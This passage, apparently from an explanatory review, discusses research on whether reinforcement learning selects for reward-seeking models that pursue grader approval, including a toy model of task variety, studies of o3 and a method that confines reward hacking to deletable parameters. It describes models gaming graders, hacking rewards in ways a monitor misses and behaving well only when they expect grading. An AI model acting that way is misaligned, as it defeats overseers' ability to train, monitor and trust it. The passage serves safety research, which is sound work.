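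Approval also stays tied to reward as the tasks change. A coding task may reward passing tests, a medical question accuracy, and a conversation politeness, but in all of them the grader's approval brings reward. A method that looks for a feature with the same relation to reward in every environment would find that approval fits perfectly.

*Physics of RL* offers the hypothesis, based on a toy mathematical model of training, that variety in training tasks may even help reward-seeking to spread. If 1,000 training updates all concern one task, a skill specific to that task gets all 1,000. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task-specific skill gets only 10, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can still benefit from every update.

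In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over, and the relation is roughly linear on log-log axes. A low starting rate therefore delays reward-seeking but does not rule it out. The model assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do, and neither assumption is certain. Understanding what users want is also useful across tasks, and would spread for the same reason. The o3 results do not settle the matter, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run and did not vary the range of tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and this may offer a way to test such arguments.

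"Approval" can also refer to several different targets. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seekers have no special advantage over models with closely related aims. One model might seek a high reward for the whole episode, and another might seek whatever return the training algorithm credits to its present action. Both do well in training but could behave differently afterwards. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses a causal graph to trace how a coding agent's ways of thinking survive training by leading to passed tests and reward-model scores, but its prediction also depends on which ways of thinking were likely before training began.

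OpenAI trained models with reinforcement learning on realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, and found that the improvements extended to quite different tests and persisted under adversarial pressure. This is some evidence that such training teaches more than narrow tricks. But a model that had learned to recognise what graders of honesty look for would also do well on those tests. Distinguishing it from an honest model would require intervening on its beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did.

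Another approach leaves the reward unchanged and changes where the model stores what it learns. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, use a monitor to detect some of the hacks during training. Updates from those runs can change only a designated set of parameters, which the developers delete afterwards. In tests on small models with simple monitors, deleting these parameters prevented both the hacks the monitor had caught and those it had missed, and the models still learned the intended task. Penalizing hacks can instead teach a model to hack in ways the monitor doesn't detect. But the method needs a monitor that catches at least some bad behaviour, and the monitor can't catch any from a reward-seeker that behaves well whenever it expects to be graded.
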